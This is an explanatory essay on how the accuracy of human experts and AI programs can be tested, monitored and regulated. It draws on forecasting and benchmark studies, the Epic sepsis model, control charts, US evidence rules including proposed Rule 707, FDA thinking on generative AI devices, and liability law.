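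People share errors too. Fingerprint examiners, for example, wrongly excluded the same prints. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that forecasters on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Having the same training made no difference. Teammates may have shared errors because they saw one another's forecasts, although people may not have joined teams at random.

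*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much larger difference between people and models. The forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the correlation comes from agreeing on a sensible probability. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, they will have the same error whatever happens.

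A hospital that wants a second reader should therefore test both readers on the same cases and count the errors they share. A program may work better with a person than with another program. For example, in the face-comparison study, averaging an examiner's judgements with a program's worked best.

### Judging competence from a few answers

People usually infer someone's wider ability from a small sample of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to work. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and their mistakes are consistent. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to find the misunderstanding.

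Models may misunderstand things in ways that no examiner expects. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it. The models included GPT-4o, and newer ones may do much better. Students can also recite definitions they can't apply, which is why good exams include problems to solve.

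Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to the next in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task and used them to build a statistical model of people's expectations. They then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models.

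GPT-4 matched expectations best for someone willing to use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for someone who required 99% confidence. Its good answers made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. At the 99% threshold, though, GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model (0.379 versus 0.392), and the expectations came from a statistical model, not directly from people deciding what to use.

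Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary example to show how a better model can give worse results. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks each model an equal number of questions in every subject they trust it with, the first will be right every time and the second two-thirds of the time.

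People can also trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people read too much into an AI system's failure at a task that is easy for humans. If a doctor couldn't count the coins on a table, nobody would trust the doctor to read a scan, but a program's failure to count coins is much weaker evidence about its other abilities.

A program that only answers "refer" or "do not refer" avoids most of this problem, because nobody needs to infer its ability at another task. For a general model, the best solution is to test it directly on each intended use, which takes little time when it can answer thousands of questions in a day. Human competence can also be narrower than people assume, as it was for the radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms.

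### Getting an easy question right every time

Someone who relies on a program every day needs it to be right repeatedly, even when the wording or picture changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote three variants of each question, changing small details but not the task. Eighteen models answered every version six times, and the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

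| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column raises the single-try accuracy to the 16th power. The models did much better than this because they tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Repeated errors are easier to find by testing, but only if the tester happens to include the version that triggers them. When one of the better models failed on a set of four versions, it usually failed on just one. On one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and mostly got the other three right.

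Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for models by keeping only questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. The 92.4% therefore doesn't predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on everyday questions.

It also can't show that people are more reliable. Each person answered only the original version of a question, once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. If people always repeated their mistakes, the figure could be as high as 91%. Kelly and colleagues did not test how often people repeat mistakes, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) re-asked people reasoning questions they had got wrong and found only moderate consistency, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark*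 (2026) compared answers to reworded questions about values, people were consistent about 85% of the time, and eight of nine models were consistent every time.

People and the models differed most clearly in which questions were hard for them. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the models' worst tasks. A tester who picks questions that people find difficult will miss many of a model's errors.

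### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.77 to 0.83, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*.

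At the cut-off the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. NHLBI, a US government health institute, describes the model as "63% effective" in its summary, but the model's area under the curve of 0.63 is not the share of cases it found.

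The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used different definitions of sepsis and its onset. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of this version gave areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

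Epic released a different kind of model in 2022, which each hospital could adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. The new model did better in all four systems, so the 2021 result no longer fairly describes Epic's current product. In August 2025, though, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model.

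The new model still performed differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital in Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while hospitals in Atlanta had to alert at 37. The Michigan hospital would miss more patients than planned if it used Atlanta's cut-off, and the Atlanta hospitals would raise many more false alarms if they used Michigan's. In Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met its definition before the model had a usable score. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own test.

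Human skill doesn't always carry over to new conditions either, as the fingerprint agencies' errors on unusually similar prints suggest. But a doctor who moves to a new hospital may notice that the patients are different and ask a colleague for help. A program will flag unfamiliar cases for a person to review only if its makers have built in a way to detect them.

### New versions and tired people

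An update can improve a program in one setting and make it worse in another. On the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra got all 16 tries right 83.4% of the time when allowed its longest reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time. With little reasoning, the older version scored 80.9% and the newer one 74.3%. Chance could explain the second difference, but a company that uses the cheaper setting would want to check before switching.

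Customers don't always choose when to switch models. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital whose supplier did this would be relying on another model's record. The hospital can protect itself by keeping a private set of test cases and running every new version on them before use, though a version that passes could still make new kinds of errors.

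Human experts change over time, but they have no version numbers to record when. A radiologist may be less accurate at the end of a night shift than at nine in the morning, and skills may fade with age or improve with training. Nobody could retest every radiologist after every bad night. The usual defence of not doing so is that people change gradually and separately, so a hospital seldom finds that all its radiologists have become worse on the same morning, whereas every copy of a program could become worse at once.

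### Checking performance after approval

The simplest way to monitor a judge is to recheck a random sample of its cases. The sample has to include negative findings, because a patient whose disease went unnoticed won't know to complain. Where later events reveal the answer, a registry of every patient's outcome can also help. A cancer registry, for example, can show which women developed breast cancer after a clear mammogram, but that may take years.

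Detecting even a large change takes many cases. Suppose a hospital rechecks 1,000 of a program's answers because the program's error rate may have doubled from 1% to 2%. The hospital should expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a doubling about 84% of the time. With only 100 cases, it would expect one error at the old rate and two at the new one, and could hardly tell the two rates apart.

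For missed disease, only patients who have the disease count. If 5% of patients have it, finding 1,000 of them means examining about 20,000.

A control chart tracks errors as they occur, so nobody has to wait for a full batch. In one version, the cumulative sum chart, each error adds 1 point and each right answer takes away 1/68 of a point, with a minimum of zero. These amounts suit a possible doubling from 1% to 2%:

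one error in 100 cases: 1 − 99/68 = −0.46

two errors in 100 cases: 2 − 98/68 = +0.56.

The total therefore stays near zero at the old error rate and climbs at the new one. If the hospital sets the alarm at 5 points, a doubled error rate will set it off after about 700 cases on average, and false alarms will occur about once every 11,000 cases.

The same chart works for a person, but much more slowly. A firearms examiner who handles about 160 cases a year would need more than four years to reach 700, even if somebody knew the right answer to every one. Hospitals that use the same program can pool their results and reach 700 in days. However, pooling can hide a local failure. If ten equally busy hospitals each have a 1% error rate and the rate doubles at one of them, the overall rate rises only to 1.1%.

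Monitoring also becomes harder when a program influences the answers used to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, but they say there is no standard solution to the problem of such changes in doctors' behaviour.

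Contradictions can reveal some errors when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that labels both true must be wrong about one. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. It can't expose a model or a human examiner that labels the false statement true and the true one false, because those answers are consistent.

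### Errors too rare to show up in a test

Suppose a program that sets drug doses makes a fatal error once in a million doses. A test of 100,000 doses would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If hospitals then used the program for ten million doses a year, it would kill about ten people a year. A doctor with the same error rate who prescribed 100,000 doses in a career would also have about a 90% chance of retiring with a clean record. The clean record doesn't show that the error rate is low enough in either case.

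Copying a program can make such errors more dangerous because every copy can fail at once. If each of 1,000 doctors has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain fatal error today, the expected number of deaths is one, and a day with hundreds is practically impossible. If 1,000 hospitals use a program with a one in 1,000 chance of failing everywhere today, the expected number is also one, but all 1,000 deaths would come on the same day. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct every copy, while correcting one doctor does little for the other 999.

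Inspecting how a system works can reveal dangers that a practical number of tests would miss, and can suggest new tests. Knowing about the Boeing 737 MAX's single sensor would have done both. With ordinary code, inspection can sometimes also rule out a danger. For example, if the last step of a dosing program refuses any dose above a fixed maximum, and nothing bypasses that step, an engineer can confirm by reading it that no input will produce a larger dose.

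Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal states to flag false statements that two models had both accepted. Its area under the curve was up to 0.82 on familiar kinds of statement, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. A tool like this helps least with unfamiliar cases, which earlier tests are also most likely to have missed.

Even if nobody can understand how a neural network chooses doses, a hospital can use simple, readable code to check that every dose it recommends is below a set maximum. The same code can check a doctor's prescriptions equally well. But it only prevents the disasters that somebody has thought of, and a dose below the maximum can still kill a patient who is allergic to the drug.

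## What courts, device regulators and licensing bodies accept as proof

A newly licensed American doctor may examine retinas, prescribe insulin and read chest X-rays without taking an accuracy test in any of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the eye-screening program IDx-DR only after it passed a trial, and only for use with one model of camera on adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy. Courts have also accepted less proof from human experts than the designers of accuracy tests would like, and are still deciding what to demand of software.

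### How American judges screen experts

Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard, while expert witnesses may also give opinions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court's ruling made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

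Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements. Whoever calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony

- will help the jury,
- is based on sufficient facts or data,
- is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The error rate is only one of the Daubert factors, and a judge may give it little weight. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. Its example was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. The Court suggested that a judge might ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. It did not insist on an accuracy test, although the tester is a black box whose accuracy could easily be tested with labelled bottles.

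### Whether experience can replace a test

PCAST wanted judges to insist, since it regarded testing as the only way to show that a forensic method works.

The FBI agreed that testing was needed and had run fingerprint studies itself, but it suggested that PCAST had overlooked relevant research. In September 2016, the Justice Department said that the omission discredited the report. PCAST asked for the missing studies and considered more than 400 papers that respondents had cited, most of which it had already reviewed. That December, the department told PCAST it had no additional studies to offer.

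The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, accused PCAST of ignoring much of the research and taking over a decision that belongs to the courts. Judges do decide what juries hear, and no rule requires a black-box study. But a judge still needs evidence to decide whether a method is reliable, and PCAST was asking what kind of evidence could show that.

In a 2021 statement, the Department of Justice rejected PCAST's claim that only appropriately designed black-box studies can establish error rates. It also disputed a premise behind PCAST's standards, that forensic comparison is a form of metrology, the science of measurement. The department argued that measurement produces a number, whereas an examiner compares features by eye and reports a category such as "source identification". That may describe the work correctly, but testing is just as necessary when the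 result is a category. Home pregnancy tests also report a category, and their makers can still count how often the answer is wrong.

The department's legal argument is better. The official notes to Rule 702 say that experience alone may be enough to support expert testimony, so a judge can admit testimony from an untested examiner. But the notes also require witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how it leads to their conclusion and why it is sufficient. The law therefore accepts an account of the reasoning where PCAST wanted a record of correct answers. Experiments on self-report give some reason to doubt such accounts, and a jury can't tell how often examiners who give them are wrong, even when the account is sincere and detailed.

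Some forensic scientists compared themselves with doctors, who often rely on experience when no good trial exists to guide treatment. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no law requires them to use "reliable principles and methods", whereas Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to do so. It concluded that forensic experts may not rely on hunches in court, although doctors may when treating patients.

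Consent is a real difference, since a defendant, unlike a patient, does not agree to be the subject of an examiner's opinion. But patients seldom know how often their doctor is wrong, so they have hardly accepted that risk. PCAST's answer explains why the law treats the two professions differently, but it doesn't give patients a reason to trust an untested diagnosis.

Some courts have since moved towards PCAST's position. In 2023, Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury that particular bullets came from the defendant's gun. The research supported testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but not that the bullets came from it. Allowing only the weaker statement is a sensible compromise when the error rate is unknown, although jurors may not notice the difference between the two.

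### Software output without an expert witness

An expert who relies on a program, such as one that analyses DNA mixtures, already has to satisfy Rule 702. The rule does not clearly apply when a police officer reports the result of a face-recognition program without knowing how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases. Whoever offers a program's output would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if that output would count as expert testimony had it come from a person.

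The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought there was no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Many objected that "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a term. Commenters also disagreed about whether unbiased validation tests could ever be enough for a court to admit AI output without an expert to vouch for the system.

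In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new version, a party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The note to the draft gives "convincing validation tests" with a low error rate as an example. A judge would also consider whether the tests resembled the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side could get access to the system.

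The draft note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. For a neural network, the expert could probably offer little else. Philosophers such as London defend a similar, modest claim that a good enough record can make up for a missing explanation.

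The draft would be stricter with programs than many courts have been with examiners. A firearms examiner can testify based on experience and an explanation, while an unexplainable program would need a measured error rate. The committee also suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes too. One defence of the difference is that lawyers can cross-examine a person, but cross-examination is a poor way to discover an error rate, because an examiner who is sincerely mistaken may answer every question well. A lawyer with access to the program could learn more by changing the photograph slightly and running it again.

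In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another solution, which is to extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI systems. Under that rule, witnesses generally may not repeat what somebody else told them in order to prove that it is true. Courts could still admit some AI statements, because the rule has many exceptions. The committee thinks the rule probably does not apply, since its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. The exceptions would also need adapting. Some depend on circumstances in which people tend to tell the truth, such as describing symptoms to a doctor, and a judge would have to decide what makes a program's statement similarly trustworthy. The most obvious basis is the program's record of accuracy, which would have to be established through validation.

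Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the revised draft, and its parent committee agreed in June to send the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

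### Licences for doctors, clearance for devices

In medicine, regulators approve doctors and devices in almost opposite ways.

| | Doctor | Device |
|---|---|---|
| What approval covers | Medicine in general | A stated use |
| Evidence before approval | A medical degree, examinations and supervised practice | Evidence about that use, often a comparison with a device already on the market |
| Taking on a new task | Usually no new licence, though a hospital may set its own conditions | Usually a new application to the FDA |
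| Who can withdraw approval | A state medical board | The FDA |

Narrow approval works well for a program that answers one question about one kind of image, but less well for a language model that can answer any medical question, because nobody could run a separate trial for each question. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The paper borrows from the training of doctors.

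Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes an approach in which a developer would first test the system on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and then confirm its competence in clinical use, much as a medical student passes examinations before seeing patients under supervision. The system could be compared with the median clinician or with a panel of clinicians, which is usually harder to outperform.

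The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that explains a diagnosis to a patient would need less evidence than one that orders treatment by itself. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if developers monitor their systems more closely afterwards. Hospitals already accept similar uncertainty about trainee doctors in exchange for closer supervision, but a senior doctor can often correct a trainee's mistake before it harms anyone. Monitoring a program through its patients' outcomes would reveal a mistake only after it had caused harm.

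Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether existing law would allow its approach. The FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and accepted answers until 19 October.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by both a system's autonomy and the consequences of an error, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for oversight based on risk. Agreement on that principle does not settle the harder question of how accurate a system must be at each level of risk.

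### Whether an examination for doctors works for a program

Others want to go further and license clinical AI systems as practitioners. Eric Bressman and colleagues raised this possibility in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, and in 2026 Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing system like the one for doctors. A licence could cover a wider range of work than a device clearance and begin with a supervised period, and a regulator could suspend it if the system performed badly.

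In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common drugs, starting with a period of supervised practice. Under the plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone in that class. Finding no mistakes would support a claim that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that is dangerous in the wrong dose, so it is hard to justify using the same number of checks for every class.

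The case for examining a program like a doctor depends on what a good mark predicts, and for doctors it predicts some outcomes. John Norcini and colleagues studied heart patients in Pennsylvania whose doctors had trained abroad, and reported in 2014 that higher marks on part of the American licensing examination went with fewer deaths. A mark about 20 points higher (one standard deviation) went with a risk of death about 4% lower. If 100 in 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that is four fewer deaths. In Canada, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues found in 2007 that doctors who did badly on the communication part of a clinical-skills examination later received more complaints.

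A written examination can leave out abilities that nearly every medical graduate has, such as remembering what the patient said ten minutes ago. Examiners rely on medical school and years of supervised work to cover much of what else the examination doesn't test. A model may pass without having the untested abilities.

In a 2025 study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in medical multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", and the accuracy of six language models fell by between about 9 and 38 percentage points. Some of the fall may come from the awkward new option, which can confuse people too, and these models are now old. But the result suggests that the models earned some of their original marks by recognising familiar answers.

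In an Oxford study led by Andrew Bean, researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. A written examination of the models could not have revealed this problem, though newer models may ask better questions.

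An examination mark can be useful evidence about a model, but regulators cannot assume that it predicts the same things for a model as for a doctor. They would have to measure what it predicts by comparing many models' marks with their results in clinical work. The NOHARM test made a limited comparison of this kind and found that marks on other medical tests were only moderately related to safe advice. The FDA's clinical confirmation stage would therefore have to supply much of the evidence that medical school and supervised practice provide about doctors. Repeating the examination with real patients' records would not be enough.

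Licensing also raises practical objections. A doctor keeps one licence for a whole career, while a developer may replace a model several times a year, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new examination. The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but it can't influence a program, only the company that makes it. Continuing checks also cost money. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's current oversight of AI favours suppliers that are well prepared for regulation and speeds up consolidation among them. Licensing could have the same effect, though a small company with an unsafe product should not be exempted just because testing is expensive.

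### Who answers for a mistake

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused harm. A wrong decision does not by itself prove malpractice. The doctor's overall accuracy is mostly irrelevant, because the court is judging the care of one patient. The doctor's reasons for the decision matter a great deal, so doctors keep notes that other doctors can later assess.

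A court cannot judge a program's care quite as it would judge a doctor's. A patient who sues the developer usually has to show that the product was defective or that the company was negligent. If a program misses 5% of cancers, as its maker stated, and one of them is this patient's, the miss does not by itself prove a defect, since every test misses some cases. The patient might have to show that a safer design was possible, which could require access to the program and an expensive expert.

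European law is becoming more favourable to patients. A European Union directive covering products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it.

When a program only advises, the doctor who follows it may still be liable. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have told the FDA that this would be unfair with generative AI devices. They want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

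That is a good argument about faults inside the model, which a doctor cannot find. It is weaker where a hospital chose an unsuitable cut-off or used the program on patients outside its approved use. A better rule would make whoever controlled the source of the error pay for it. Even that rule becomes complicated when one company builds a device on another company's model. The FDA paper suggests that the model's maker could file technical information with the agency for device companies to refer to. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the company selling the device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

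In court, a person harmed by an expert's mistake often has less protection than a patient. American law generally shields witnesses from lawsuits over their testimony, so a defendant's main remedies are cross-examination and appeal. After the Madrid fingerprint mistake, the US government apologised to Brandon Mayfield and paid him $2 million, but the police had found the print's real source. Others whom an examiner or a program wrongly identifies may have no such evidence, which makes the mistake hard to prove.
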